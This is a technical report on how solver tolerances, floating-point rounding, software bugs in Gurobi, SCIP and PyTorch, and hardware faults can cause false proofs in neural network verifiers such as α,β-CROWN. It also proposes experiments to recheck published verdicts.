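According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver by default accepts a solution that violates a constraint by up to 0.000001. It treats a variable as a whole number if its value is within 0.00001 of a whole number. Both tolerances are absolute, so they are strict for a network whose neuron values reach 1,000 and loose for one whose values stay below 0.001. These figures are from the version 13.0 manual. Gurobi has since released version 14.0, and its *What's New* advertises "greater solution precision" without quantifying it.

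Gurobi also warns that its solver may report the same model as feasible in one run and infeasible in another. Its example is a variable x with x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻¹⁰. No number satisfies both constraints, but x = 0 violates the second by far less than the tolerance, so the answer can depend on the algorithm and on whether presolve (the solver's initial simplification of the model) is on. This ambiguity is not dangerous in a verifier, because the wrong answer here, "feasible", would only be a false alarm.

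The caveat about MILPs is more serious. A user can check the solution to a linear program by measuring how far it and its multipliers violate their constraints. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* says that there is no simple check for an MILP, and that Gurobi is "unable to provide a mathematical proof that the solution returned is truly optimal". If the solver is minimising F, "optimal" means that no input gives a lower value, which is what a verifier needs to know.

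Even when the solver makes no errors, a verifier can accept a false proof if it uses the value of the best solution found instead of the proven lower bound. Gurobi stops by default when the two are within 0.01 percent of each other. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* explains that a zero gap would take longer and run into the limits of finite precision. Suppose a verifier minimises N(x) to prove that N(x) > 1,000. Gurobi could return 1,000.05 as the optimum when the true minimum is 999.96. Comparing F with zero avoids the problem, because subtracting 0.01 percent of a positive number never makes it negative.

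### The leak through a big-M constraint

In the ReLU encoding, the integrality tolerance can allow a neuron that should be off to have a small positive output. If a neuron's input z lies between −1,000 and 1,000, its output y must satisfy y ≤ 1,000δ, where δ should be 0 when the neuron is off, forcing y to be 0. But the solver also accepts δ = 0.00001 as a whole number, and the constraint then allows y to be as large as 0.01. Gurobi describes the same effect for big-M constraints in general, and notes that with an M of one million, a variable that should be 0 can reach almost 10.

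The "on" state also allows an error. With δ = 0.99999, the constraint y ≤ z − ℓ(1 − δ) lets the output exceed the input by 0.01. These errors can add up, so if 100 such neurons feed a neuron in the next layer with weights of 1, that neuron's input can be wrong by 1.

The tolerance loosens the problem. Every real behaviour of the network has δ equal to exactly 0 or 1 and satisfies all four constraints, so the tolerance doesn't exclude any of them. It only adds behaviours that the network doesn't have, which cannot raise the minimum. Suppose the property is 0.005 − y > 0 and the neuron is off throughout the box. The property holds because y is always 0, but the solver may return y = 0.01 as a counterexample, which is a false alarm.

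Reducing the tolerance can replace false alarms with false proofs. Gurobi's support staff warn that at a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, the solver may treat a binary variable that is almost 1 as 0 and so fix it at the wrong value. The modelling-software company AIMMS similarly warns in *GUROBI General Feasibility* that Gurobi may wrongly conclude that a problem is infeasible if the feasibility tolerance is too low. The tolerance allows for the solver's rounding errors, so if it is too small, a genuine solution can fail the feasibility test.

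Tighter limits on each neuron are a better remedy, provided the limits are valid. If the verifier can show that z never exceeds 10, the leak in the "off" state shrinks to 0.0001 at the default tolerance.

### Which solver errors are dangerous

| Solver error | Effect in a verifier |
|---|---|
| Accepts a point that slightly violates the constraints | False alarm |
| Declares a feasible problem infeasible | False proof |
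| Reports a lower bound above the true minimum | False proof, if the bound is positive and the true minimum is not |
| Calls a solution optimal when a better one exists | False proof, if only the better one is a counterexample |
| Crashes or runs out of time | No verdict |

A harmless error inside the solver can turn into a dangerous one. One defect that Gurobi fixed in version 11.0.0 caused the solver to discard a solution that slightly violated the constraints but still prune the search tree. The solver was right to reject the solution, but it should have kept searching that branch, which might have contained a genuine one.

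Poor scaling can produce a wrong "infeasible" without any programming error. Gurobi shows this by multiplying the columns of a test problem called pilotnov by random factors, which amounts to changing the units of the variables. This should not change the optimum, and with factors of up to 10⁷ it did not, although by then the solver was printing warnings about the quality of its solution. With factors of up to 10⁸, the solver stopped almost at once and returned "infeasible or unbounded", which Gurobi says is not a bug.

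The rescaled coefficients ran from about 10⁻¹³ to 10¹⁵, a far wider range than a normal network would produce. But Gurobi recommends keeping coefficients within six orders of magnitude, and a network with a few weights near 10⁻⁹ and neuron bounds near 1,000 would exceed that. Gurobi prints the coefficient range at the start of each run, so an applicant can easily reject "infeasible" answers for badly scaled models.

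### Rechecking every discarded case

Hoen and Gleixner rechecked each decision SCIP made to close a case, because the final answer alone doesn't show whether a solver's reasoning was sound. They used two existing collections of problems, one of 57 that SCIP solves easily and one of 50 that are numerically hard because of wide coefficient ranges or poor conditioning (a tendency to magnify small errors).

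| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 57 | 50 |
| No wrong decision | 55 | 25 |
| No wrong decision, and finished within three hours | 49 | 11 |
| Closed cases | 19,952,937 | 8,389,838 |
| Share of wrong decisions | 0.0002% | 0.005% |

The figure of 25 out of 50 makes SCIP look slightly more reliable than it is, because 14 of the 25 runs without a wrong decision hit the time limit before making all their decisions. SCIP finished 31 of the hard problems and made at least one wrong decision on 20 of them.

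Even a small error rate matters because a single proof can involve many cases. If errors occurred at random, a proof with 10,000 closed cases would contain at least one error about 42 percent of the time at the rate for hard problems, and about 2 percent of the time at the rate for easy ones. But the errors cluster. Two of the 57 easy problems account for all the errors in that collection, and one hard problem accounts for about half of the errors in the hard collection. Many wrong decisions also leave the final answer correct. On an easy problem called VPM2, SCIP made 39 wrong decisions out of 688,018 and still found the right answer.

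A verifier's user needs to know which way the wrong final answers went. All the problems are minimisations, so an answer that is too low would lead to a false alarm and one that is too high to a false proof. These examples show the range:

| Problem | SCIP's answer | Exact answer | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALU10_7 | 83 | At least 1,243,230 | False alarm |
| BERND2 | 11,209 | 113,091 | False alarm |
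| NS1866531 | 0 | 10 | False alarm |
| DANO3_4 | 576.435224722 | 576.435224707 | False proof, by 0.000000015 |
| PRODPLAN2 | −239,399.435140992 | −239,399.435141407 | False proof, by 0.0000004 |
| AIM-200 | Infeasible | 200 | False proof |

The very large errors mostly come from SCIP accepting a solution that slightly violates the constraints, as in the big-M leak. In DANO3_4 and PRODPLAN2 the error is in the direction that could cause a false proof, but a verifier that required F to exceed zero by 0.001 would be unaffected.

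The exception is AIM-200, where SCIP closed 7,414 cases, wrongly declared one of them infeasible, and so reported that the whole problem had no solution. Hoen and Gleixner also ran each problem with its variables and constraints in a different order. On the reordered AIM-200, SCIP closed 9,534 cases, again got one wrong, and again reported that the problem was infeasible. An applicant who reran the solver on a shuffled model as a simple check would have got the same wrong answer both times.

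Hoen and Gleixner then reduced SCIP's feasibility tolerance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. This removed many of the errors, and on AIM-200 SCIP either found a genuine solution or ran out of time. On some other problems it still accepted slightly infeasible solutions. The search trees also grew considerably, so SCIP made more decisions that could be wrong, and on the problem BLEND2 the result no longer passed the recheck.

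### From SCIP to Gurobi on a neural network

Hoen and Gleixner ran SCIP as a plain branch-and-bound solver after only a few simplifications. Gurobi adds elaborate presolve, cutting planes and other shortcuts, any of which can discard a solution. The study therefore provides little evidence about these parts of a commercial solver.

The problems in both collections also differ from network verification problems, as they date from 2011, several years before researchers began to encode ReLU networks as MILPs. Networks are easier in that every neuron has finite bounds and well-trained weights seldom span an extreme range. But they can also be harder, because a single constraint may sum hundreds of terms with fractional coefficients, and rounding errors can pass from layer to layer.

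The closest evidence for trained networks comes from Isac and colleagues, who checked Marabou's proofs for ACAS Xu. The check rejected about 0.005 percent of the closed cases, similar to SCIP's rate on hard problems, but the faults were in the proofs, not in Marabou's decisions. This result does not transfer directly to Gurobi either, because Marabou uses a different solver and search.

A true property also gives the solver a problem with no solution. Hoen and Gleixner found such problems particularly troublesome, because a floating-point solver sometimes accepts a slightly violated point where no exact solution exists. This mostly makes a verifier fail to prove properties that hold, which is annoying but does not produce a false proof.

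### Programming errors

A safety margin protects against most rounding errors because they are usually small, but a programming error can change the solver's result by any amount. Several documented ones changed it by more than any reasonable margin would cover.

The MILP solver SCIP grew from about 704,000 lines of code to more than a million in ten years. *MIP-DD* (Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner, 2024) describes a program that helps its developers find bugs by taking a problem on which a solver fails and removing parts of it for as long as the failure remains. Early versions of the program contributed to 24 of the 51 documented MILP bug fixes in SCIP versions 8.0.1 to 8.1.1.

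One of those bugs resembles the faulty limit on the toy neuron. A presolve routine was meant to compute the largest value that a weighted sum could reach, but an indexing mistake made it use the first variable's limits for every variable. In the reduced example, it obtained 153,600 instead of the correct 313,600. A user had reported the original failure more than three years earlier. The failure occurred only with SCIP's aggressive presolve settings.

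Another bug involved cutting planes. With some optional cuts switched on, SCIP reported a solution with a value of 23,706 as optimal when the true minimum was 11,460. One routine assumed that no solution could be better than the point it was trying to cut off. A second routine sometimes passed it points for which this was false, so the cut removed the best solution, which in a verifier could have been the counterexample.

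Hoen and colleagues also found an error caused by rounding and program logic together. PaPILO, a presolve library that SCIP uses, divided a tiny negative difference by a very small coefficient and got an upper bound just below zero for an integer variable. It rounded this down to −1, below the variable's lower bound, and reported the problem as infeasible, although a solution existed within the solver's tolerance.

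Zhou, Xu and Sun (2026), in *Validating Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers*, searched for bugs more systematically. Their program, Flip, picks a solution first and then generates random constraints that the solution satisfies, so a solver that answers "infeasible" must be wrong. To make an infeasible problem, Flip adds a constraint that asks for a better value than the known optimum. Zhou and colleagues set the feasibility tolerance to 10⁻⁹ and the permitted gap to zero in every solver, so that different settings would not look like bugs. The developers confirmed 67 bugs:

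| Solver | Confirmed bugs | Wrong answers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP | 23 | 9 | 14 |
| CBC (open source) | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| HiGHS | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Mosek (commercial) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gurobi | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Gurobi did best, and a separate week of testing found no bugs in it. But both of its wrong answers were of a kind that can lead to a false proof. It called one solution optimal when a better one existed, and it declared a feasible problem infeasible. HiGHS also returned a false "infeasible" with its default settings.

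Xintong's post on Gurobi's support forum, *Gurobi presolve mistakenly reports infeasibility for a feasible instance*, includes the full problem that the solver wrongly reported as infeasible. The problem has two variables and six constraints. The point x₀ = −12, x₁ = 64 satisfies every constraint with at least 50 to spare, so numerical tolerances don't explain the error. Gurobi 12.0.2 solved the problem correctly with default settings but reported it as infeasible with the more aggressive setting Presolve=2. Gurobi fixed the error in version 12.0.3.

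Cautious solver settings can introduce errors. In *Potential Numerical Bug in MIP Solving*, Xintong describes a small integer problem whose minimum is 1,593.39. Gurobi found this minimum with default settings, and also with an integrality tolerance of 10⁻⁹. When Xintong kept that tolerance and also turned off cutting planes and some presolve reductions, Gurobi returned 1,616.04 as both the optimum and the lower bound. A verifier trying to prove that the value always exceeds 1,600 would have produced a false proof. The solution that Gurobi missed satisfies every constraint by a margin of more than 12. Gurobi's support staff attributed the result to the combination of settings and the limits of floating-point numbers.

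The company's release notes show that such reports are not isolated. Gurobi lists these among the errors it fixed in the 12.0 series:

- a wrong claim of infeasibility from LP presolve, which removed constraints too aggressively (12.0.3)
- a numerical problem in a cutting-plane routine that could lead to wrong answers (12.0.1)
- numerical problems in presolve that could lead to a wrong declaration of infeasibility (12.0.0)
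- a wrong answer with IntegralityFocus=1, a setting meant to limit leaks like the one through the big-M constraint (12.0.0)

The notes don't show how common wrong answers are, because nobody outside the company knows how many problems its customers solved correctly over the same period. A long list of errors may just reflect careful reporting.

Gurobi's list of known issues for version 13.0 has three entries, none of which concerns a wrong answer. This is mildly reassuring, but a wrong answer can be listed only after someone notices it, and users can easily miss a false "infeasible" when they were hoping for that result.

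### Measuring the risk on trained networks

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) obtained false "verified" verdicts from MIPVerify with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. How often this happens with ordinary trained networks is an open question, and two experiments would do much to answer it.

The first experiment would repeat Hoen and Gleixner's study on trained networks. Researchers would encode competition benchmarks such as ACAS Xu and the mnistfc networks as MILPs, solve them with SCIP, and recheck every solved case. They should report wrong infeasibility decisions and overstated bounds separately from slightly violated solutions, because only the first two can lead to false proofs. They should also record the size of each error, because small errors may be easy to guard against. For example, if every overstated bound is wrong by less than 0.000001,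 a modest safety margin would be enough.

Gurobi doesn't provide a record of its closed cases, so the second experiment would have to rely on its final answers. As in Flip, the researchers would start from a known solution. They would choose an input, compute the network's output in exact fractions, and state a property that this output violates by a chosen amount. The neuron values would then form an exact solution of the MILP, so any "infeasible" answer would be a false proof.

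If a large part of the input box violates the property, the solver will probably find a counterexample quickly and never reach the steps that might fail. The researchers should therefore search hard for the most extreme output over the box and then set the threshold just inside it, so that very few inputs violate the property. They should vary the size of the violation from about 0.1 down to 10⁻⁹ and repeat each problem with different tolerances, presolve settings and constraint orderings.

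If a test of 30,000 independently drawn problems produced no false proofs, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the error rate for problems of that kind would be about one in 10,000. If false proofs appeared only when the violation was close to the solver's tolerance, an applicant could prevent them by requiring a larger margin. If they also appeared when the violation was 0.1, a larger margin would not help, and the applicant would need a certificate for each "infeasible" answer.

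## Do PyTorch and CUDA errors lead to false proofs?

On most benchmarks α,β-CROWN doesn't need a MILP solver, so its verdicts depend on numbers that PyTorch and CUDA compute. Those numbers can be wrong because of rounding, a software bug, a faulty chip or a tampered package. As with solver errors, a safety margin helps mainly against rounding.

### Rounding, summation order and TF32

The order in which a computer adds numbers can determine whether a bound is valid. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. Computed from left to right in single precision, the result is 0 instead of 1, because single precision can store only even numbers just above 2²⁴. Double precision gives 1.

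Suppose a verifier needs the lower bound 0.5 − (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴), which is exactly −0.5. The property is unproven, but one way of computing the bound makes it look proved:

| Arithmetic | First step inside the brackets | Computed lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Either | −0.5 |
| Single precision, round to nearest | 2²⁴ + 1 | 0.5 (too high) |
| Single precision, round to nearest | 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ | −0.5 |
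| Single precision, directed rounding | 2²⁴ + 1 | −1.5 |

Directed rounding gives a loose but valid bound here. Rounding errors arise in the same way in trained networks, but they are much smaller because these networks rarely contain numbers this large.

PyTorch's users do not control the order of addition. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), the same calculation may give slightly different results in different releases, on different platforms, or on a CPU and a GPU. Multiplying two matrices as part of a batch may also give a different result from multiplying them alone. In a verifier, the bound for one box can therefore depend on how many other boxes the GPU is processing, and an engineer who reruns that box alone may not reproduce the bound that led to the verdict.

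An applicant can find out the order in which a library adds numbers by using FPRev, a tool that infers the order from the library's behaviour. FPRev is cited in *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network computations across different hardware. Some libraries always use the same order, but they are slower. A fixed order makes a bound reproducible but does not guarantee that it is valid, because the order that gave 0.5 in the table would give 0.5 every time.

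Very large numbers can also overflow during a calculation, even when the correct result would fit. The length of a vector with two entries of 10²⁰ is about 1.4 × 10²⁰, which fits in single precision, but PyTorch returns infinity because the squares of the entries do not fit. According to PyTorch's documentation, one device may return a finite number where another returns infinity or NaN. A NaN can make a carelessly written verifier drop a box, so the verifier should test every bound with PyTorch's function for detecting non-finite values before it closes a case.

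The largest documented errors come from TensorFloat-32 (TF32), a mode that speeds up matrix products and convolutions on NVIDIA chips from the Ampere generation onwards. TF32 keeps only the first 10 bits of each input's fraction, compared with 23 in ordinary single precision, so a weight of 1.0004 becomes 1. If the true lower bound is 1.0002 − 1.0004 × 1 = −0.0002, a verifier that computes the product in TF32 gets +0.0002 and accepts the property.

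PyTorch's current defaults differ by operation:

| Operation | TF32 by default | Networks that mainly use it |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | Off | Fully connected networks, such as ACAS Xu |
| Convolution | On | Many image classifiers |

A verifier that bounds an image classifier with PyTorch's convolution routines will use TF32 on a suitable GPU, such as the Ampere-based A10G in VNN-COMP 2026, unless its developers have turned TF32 off. They can easily change the wrong setting. PyTorch has a precision setting whose strictest value, "highest", keeps matrix products in single precision but does not affect convolutions, which need a separate switch.

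An older edition of PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* lists TF32 as on by default for matrix multiplication too. PyTorch's developers changed this before version 2.0, the oldest that auto_LiRPA accepts. Because defaults can change, a qualification record should include the precision settings as well as the version number. In an older example from PyTorch, a large matrix product had a maximum error of 0.0031 in single precision. With TF32, the calculation was about seven times faster, but its relative error was about a hundred times larger.

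Moving to another manufacturer's chip can change the direction of the error. AMD's MI300 rounds down when it adds TF32 products, so its results tend to be slightly too low, whereas NVIDIA's chips round to nearest. If a verifier relied on the AMD chip's bias to keep its lower bounds safe, the same bias would make its upper bounds unsafe.

### Defects in PyTorch and its compiler

A defect can produce a much larger error than rounding does, without a crash or a warning. The most detailed recent count concerns torch.compile, an optional part of PyTorch that translates a program into faster code. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, looked at 296 reports that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority over one year. Of these, 138 concerned torch.compile, and 57 of the 138 were about silently wrong results.

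They then searched two years of closed reports, up to April 2025, and found 116 confirmed bugs of this kind with a known cause. Six categories cover 106 of them. The last column suggests where a verifier that used the compiler could encounter each one:

| Faulty part of the compiler | Bugs | Usual trigger | Possible place in a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-place updates | 25 | Changing an array through a second reference to the same memory | Keeping α between 0 and 1, updating neuron limits |
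| Generated low-level code | 23 | Extreme inputs to functions such as tanh | Networks with smooth activations |
| Translation of operations | 21 | Unusual parameters, empty arrays, certain sequences of operations | A layer with no undecided neurons |
| Capture of the program | 18 | Ordinary Python logic, changes to global settings | Loops over layers and cases |
| Memory layout | 14 | Rearranging an array in memory | Reshaping arrays between layers |
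| Reuse of compiled code | 5 | Repeated calls while stored values change | New limits and splits for each box |

The rarest category is the most worrying for branch and bound. In one example, six calls to a small program should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, but the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 because the compiler had stopped tracking changes to a stored value. A verifier calls the same bounding code thousands of times with different limits. If it reused a safe box's result for the next box, it could discard a box that contained a counterexample.

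Li, Li and colleagues tried five leading tools for testing such compilers. Together, the tools detected only 33.8 percent of the bugs in the test set and none of those in program capture or code reuse. Most existing tools compile a model and run it once, so they cannot find errors that appear only on later calls. An applicant whose test suite restarts the verifier for every small problem could miss the same errors. Li, Li and colleagues' own method uses a language model to modify existing tests. It found 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed.

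By default, PyTorch doesn't compile anything, so an applicant can avoid torch.compile bugs by confirming that the verifier never calls it, or by switching it off. A ReLU network also needs only a few common operations, and other users would soon notice a gross error in them.

That argument is weaker for rare array shapes and new chips. The other 158 high-priority reports concerned parts of PyTorch outside the compiler, and the study does not break them down by symptom. NVIDIA's release notes also list faults in the CUDA libraries that produce wrong results, but not how often users encountered them. An applicant can run the relevant shapes on the actual GPU and compare the results with a slow, exact calculation.

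A defect leads to a false proof only if it moves a bound in the unsafe direction. A large, arbitrary error in a single bound is about as likely to go in that direction as in the safe one, so this requirement gives little protection.

### Hardware faults and tampered packages

A processor can return wrong results even when all the software is correct. In 2021, engineers at Meta described a processor core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, although it handled 1.1⁵² correctly. They traced the fault after files went missing during decompression. Repeating the calculation on the same core would have given the same wrong answer, so an applicant who wants to guard against such faults should repeat the verification on a different machine.

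Errors of this kind are rare on GPUs too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 16,000 GPUs, it attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption. That is about one per 400 years of GPU time. The true rate may be higher, because this figure leaves out corruption that nobody noticed. Even so, a verification run that takes a few hours on one GPU is unlikely to be affected.

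Qualification tests are poorly suited to detecting tampering. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. PyTorch's nightly builds (daily test versions) needed a package of the same name from PyTorch's own index, but the installer gave PyPI priority. For about five days, Linux users who installed a nightly build could receive the attacker's package, which collected files and keys and sent them to an outside server. The stable releases were not affected.

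The malicious package stole data and did not alter any arithmetic. But code that runs inside the same process as PyTorch can change any number in the computation. It could change the numbers for only one network, and tests on other networks would still pass. Directed rounding and safety margins don't help against this. The defence is ordinary software security, which means using a stable release, recording a cryptographic hash of every installed file, and checking the files against those hashes before each run that produces evidence.

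### Rounding errors and the margins of proofs

Rounding error can make the verifier accept a false property only if that property is almost true. Suppose the total rounding error in a computed lower bound is at most e. The exact bound cannot exceed the true minimum of F, so the computed bound can exceed that minimum by at most e. If the computed bound is positive, the true minimum must be greater than −e, so any violation the verifier misses is smaller than e. A verifier can prevent these false proofs too by requiring every computed bound to exceed e.

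A small violation can be harmful. If two advisories in a collision-avoidance network have almost equal scores, a difference of 0.00001 decides which one the pilot sees. But such a violation usually affects only a thin region of inputs where the two scores are nearly equal.

The size of e depends mostly on the arithmetic. Each hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons, so a typical sum has 50 products. If their absolute values add up to 1,000, the standard error formula gives these limits:

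| Arithmetic | Largest possible error in the sum |
|---|---|
| TF32 | About 2 |
| Single precision | About 0.003 |
| Double precision | About 0.000000000006 |

These are worst cases for one sum, and the actual error is normally much smaller because individual rounding errors partly cancel. But errors from one layer pass into the next, where large weights can magnify them. A verifier's developers would need to track the error through the whole network to get a reliable value of e.

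Small errors in the limits on hidden neurons do less harm than the earlier toy example might suggest. If rounding turns an upper limit of 0.000001 into 0, the verifier wrongly treats the neuron as always off. But its real output never exceeds 0.000001, so the effect on the next layer is tiny unless the weights there are very large. The limit in the toy example was wrong by 1, which is the sort of error a defect could cause.

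Researchers have nevertheless found false results caused by a certifier's own rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) cites 2024 work by Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein on programs that compute a certified radius, the distance within which no change to the input can alter a classifier's answer. Rounding made some of these radii slightly too large, and Jin and colleagues found inputs within the extra distance that did change the answer. Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic in their own calculations, so the same problem could affect it.

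### When the deployed network computes different numbers

A verifier with perfect arithmetic can still prove a property that the network on the aircraft does not have, because the proof is usually about a network computed in real numbers, while the aircraft's computer rounds at every step. Replacing the PyTorch installation that ran the verifier would not remove this mismatch.

| | Error in the verifier's arithmetic | Mismatch with the deployed network |
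|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | The bound does not hold for the real-number network | The deployed network does not compute the real-number function |
| Where the fault arises | The computer that runs the verifier | The computer that runs the network |
| Remedy | Directed rounding or exact arithmetic in the verifier | A limit on how far the deployed outputs can drift |

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, gave early evidence that floating-point error matters by finding inputs that contradicted the answers of two verifiers. MIPVerify gave wrong answers for an ordinary trained network, even though it is complete, meaning that its analysis leaves no slack around the true answer. They misled CROWN, a conservative verifier, with a network built for the purpose. This leaves open whether the slack in a conservative method's bounds absorbs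 the rounding error in ordinary networks.

In a March 2026 study, Murray tested this hope on the formally verified certifier by Tobler, Syeda and Murray. The certifier calculates in exact fractions, so any counterexample must come from rounding in the deployed network. Its test requires the winning score to lead by more than Lε, where ε is the permitted change to the input and L limits how fast the lead can shrink.

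Murray found 30 counterexamples for each of three image classifiers running in single precision, then stopped looking. The changes to the input were tiny, with ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In half precision, a 16-bit format, ε was much larger, between about 0.0004 and 0.009. In double precision, it was at or below 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The slack in the certifier's bounds therefore doesn't make its answers sound for the deployed network.

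Murray searched for changed images that would contradict a certificate at the values of ε people use for these classifiers (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141) and found none. This is reassuring for normally trained networks, although the search could have missed counterexamples. When an adversary had chosen the weights, Murray found counterexamples to 24, 204 and 370 certificates for ordinary test images on the three models.

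The corrected test subtracts an allowance for rounding from the lead:

computed lead − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

E₁ limits the rounding error at the original image, and E₂ limits it at every image within distance ε. The test needs both because L applies only to the real-number network. E₁ relates the computed lead to the exact lead at the original image, L limits how much the exact lead can change between the original image and the changed one, and E₂ relates the exact lead to the computed lead at the changed image. Before using these limits, the certifier also confirms that no number can overflow.

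The new test rejected every certificate that the searches had contradicted. It also rejected some certificates that may well be correct, because E₁ and E₂ are worst-case limits. To tighten them, Murray's program can run the network in double precision at the original image and measure how large the values and the rounding errors really are. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each version certified:

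| Model | Real arithmetic assumed | Rounding included, worst case | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (physics data) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

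The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the size of the inputs relative to the permitted change, not from the size of the network, since EMNIST-ByClass uses the same architecture. Rounding errors grow with the whole input, while the certificate only has to cover the change. The input vector is about 207 times as long as the permitted change for CIFAR-10 and about 35 times as long for EMNIST-ByClass. Rounding is therefore likely to matter most when inputs are large and the verified region is small.

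The correction applies to fully connected networks whose arithmetic follows the standard floating-point rules. It doesn't cover GPU routines that merge several operations or use lower precision. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that produced these figures is unverified Python.

The deployed network's arithmetic may not be fully specified. Verifiers usually receive a network in the ONNX file format, which has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation explains the convolution operator in a single sentence and refers readers to PyTorch and other libraries for details of some operators. Two programs can therefore follow the format and still add the same products in different orders. Szász and colleagues found that none of the verifiers they tested was sound for every deployment environment.

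One response is to verify the C code that will run on the aircraft instead of an idealised network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general-purpose verifiers for C programs on 912 problems with known answers. The problems ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. One problem concerns SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In single precision, however, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

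On average, the tools answered 11 percent of the problems correctly and 3 percent incorrectly, so about one answer in five was wrong. The verdicts also depended on how the tool modelled the C mathematics library, which supplies functions such as tanh. Manino and colleagues ran the tools without any added code for these functions, then with the code from MUSL, a widely used library, and from CORE-MATH, which rounds its results correctly. Two tools show how much this mattered:

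| Tool and type of error | No library code | MUSL | CORE-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| PeSCo, false proofs | 10 | 27 | 10 |
| CBMC, false alarms | 121 | 25 | 69 |

The extra code helped CBMC avoid false alarms, but MUSL's version almost tripled PeSCo's false proofs. These are failures of C verifiers, so they are little evidence of how reliable α,β-CROWN is. They do show that verifying C code adds another external component, the mathematics library, and that a tool's verdict can depend on which library is used. A ReLU network largely avoids this problem because it does not need the library's functions. For a network with tanh or sigmoid activations, the applicant would have to verify the version of the library that the aircraft uses.

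### Rerunning published verdicts with directed rounding

Researchers could measure the effect of the verifier's own arithmetic by rechecking existing proofs. They could start with the 1,982 "verified" verdicts that α,β-CROWN returned on the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026. They would rerun the verifier and save its α and β values and its tree of cases, and a separate program would recompute every bound with directed rounding. That program should not use PyTorch or CUDA, so that the recheck can also reveal defects and hardware faults.

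A failed recheck would not by itself mean that the verdict was wrong, because directed rounding also loosens correct bounds. The researchers would have to examine each failure:

| Result | Conclusion about the real-number network |
|---|---|
| Every bound stays positive | The property holds |
| A bound fails, but more splitting or exact arithmetic completes the proof | The property holds, although the original proof had a gap |
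| A bound fails, and exact arithmetic confirms a counterexample | The verdict was a false proof |
| A bound fails, and neither a proof nor a counterexample turns up | The verdict remains in doubt |

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, did a similar recheck for a different family of networks. They computed their certificates in double precision, then verified most of the reported ones again with outward rounding. The second check still relied on one assumption about the mathematics library, which they tested by measurement. Their guarantee covers the real-number network, not a deployed single-precision version, and the proposed recheck of α,β-CROWN would have the same limit.

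The recheck should use double precision, as Murray's experiments with GPUPoly show. GPUPoly already rounds its bounds outward, and Murray ran it in three ways. The figures are the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and GPUPoly could also verify:

| Model | Double-precision bounds, real-number network | Double-precision bounds, single-precision network | Single-precision bounds, single-precision network |
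|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The middle column slightly favors GPUPoly because it leaves out some of the network's rounding. Even so, directed rounding in single precision eliminated nearly all the proofs on four of the five models. Murray also found that GPUPoly lost no proofs on any of the models when allowing for a network's rounding in double precision, so rounding at that precision is too small to matter for these proofs.

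A double-precision recheck would therefore probably confirm most of α,β-CROWN's verdicts. The exceptions are likely to be properties that hold by a tiny margin, and image classifiers if the original run used TF32. Branch-and-bound also stops splitting a box as soon as its bound becomes positive, so some boxes may pass by very little even when the property holds by a wide margin. If those boxes fail the recheck, splitting them further should fix the problem.

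The researchers should also compare each original bound with the recomputed one. If the two differ by more than the rounding formula allows, the cause is probably a defect or a faulty chip, and the researchers should investigate it even when the verdict is correct.

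## What checking costs, what it covers and when it is independent

Rechecking α,β-CROWN's bounds would require new software, but some solvers and verifiers already produce proofs that a separate program can check. Tests of these tools show how much time this adds and which steps the proofs leave out.

### Exact solving in SCIP 10

SCIP 10, released in November 2025, has a mode that solves MILPs without any tolerances. Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*. The solver reads every coefficient as an exact fraction but solves most of its linear programs in floating point, then corrects the resulting bounds with safe dual bounds. It calls an exact LP solver if the correction fails and at a few chosen points, for example when a bound is close to the value at which SCIP would discard the subproblem.

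SCIP's proofs in the VIPR format use only three kinds of step:

- adding up earlier constraints with nonnegative multipliers, as in a Farkas certificate
- rounding the limit on an integer sum, as in the rule for checking cutting planes
- combining cases, so that a bound that holds both for δ = 0 and for δ = 1 holds in general

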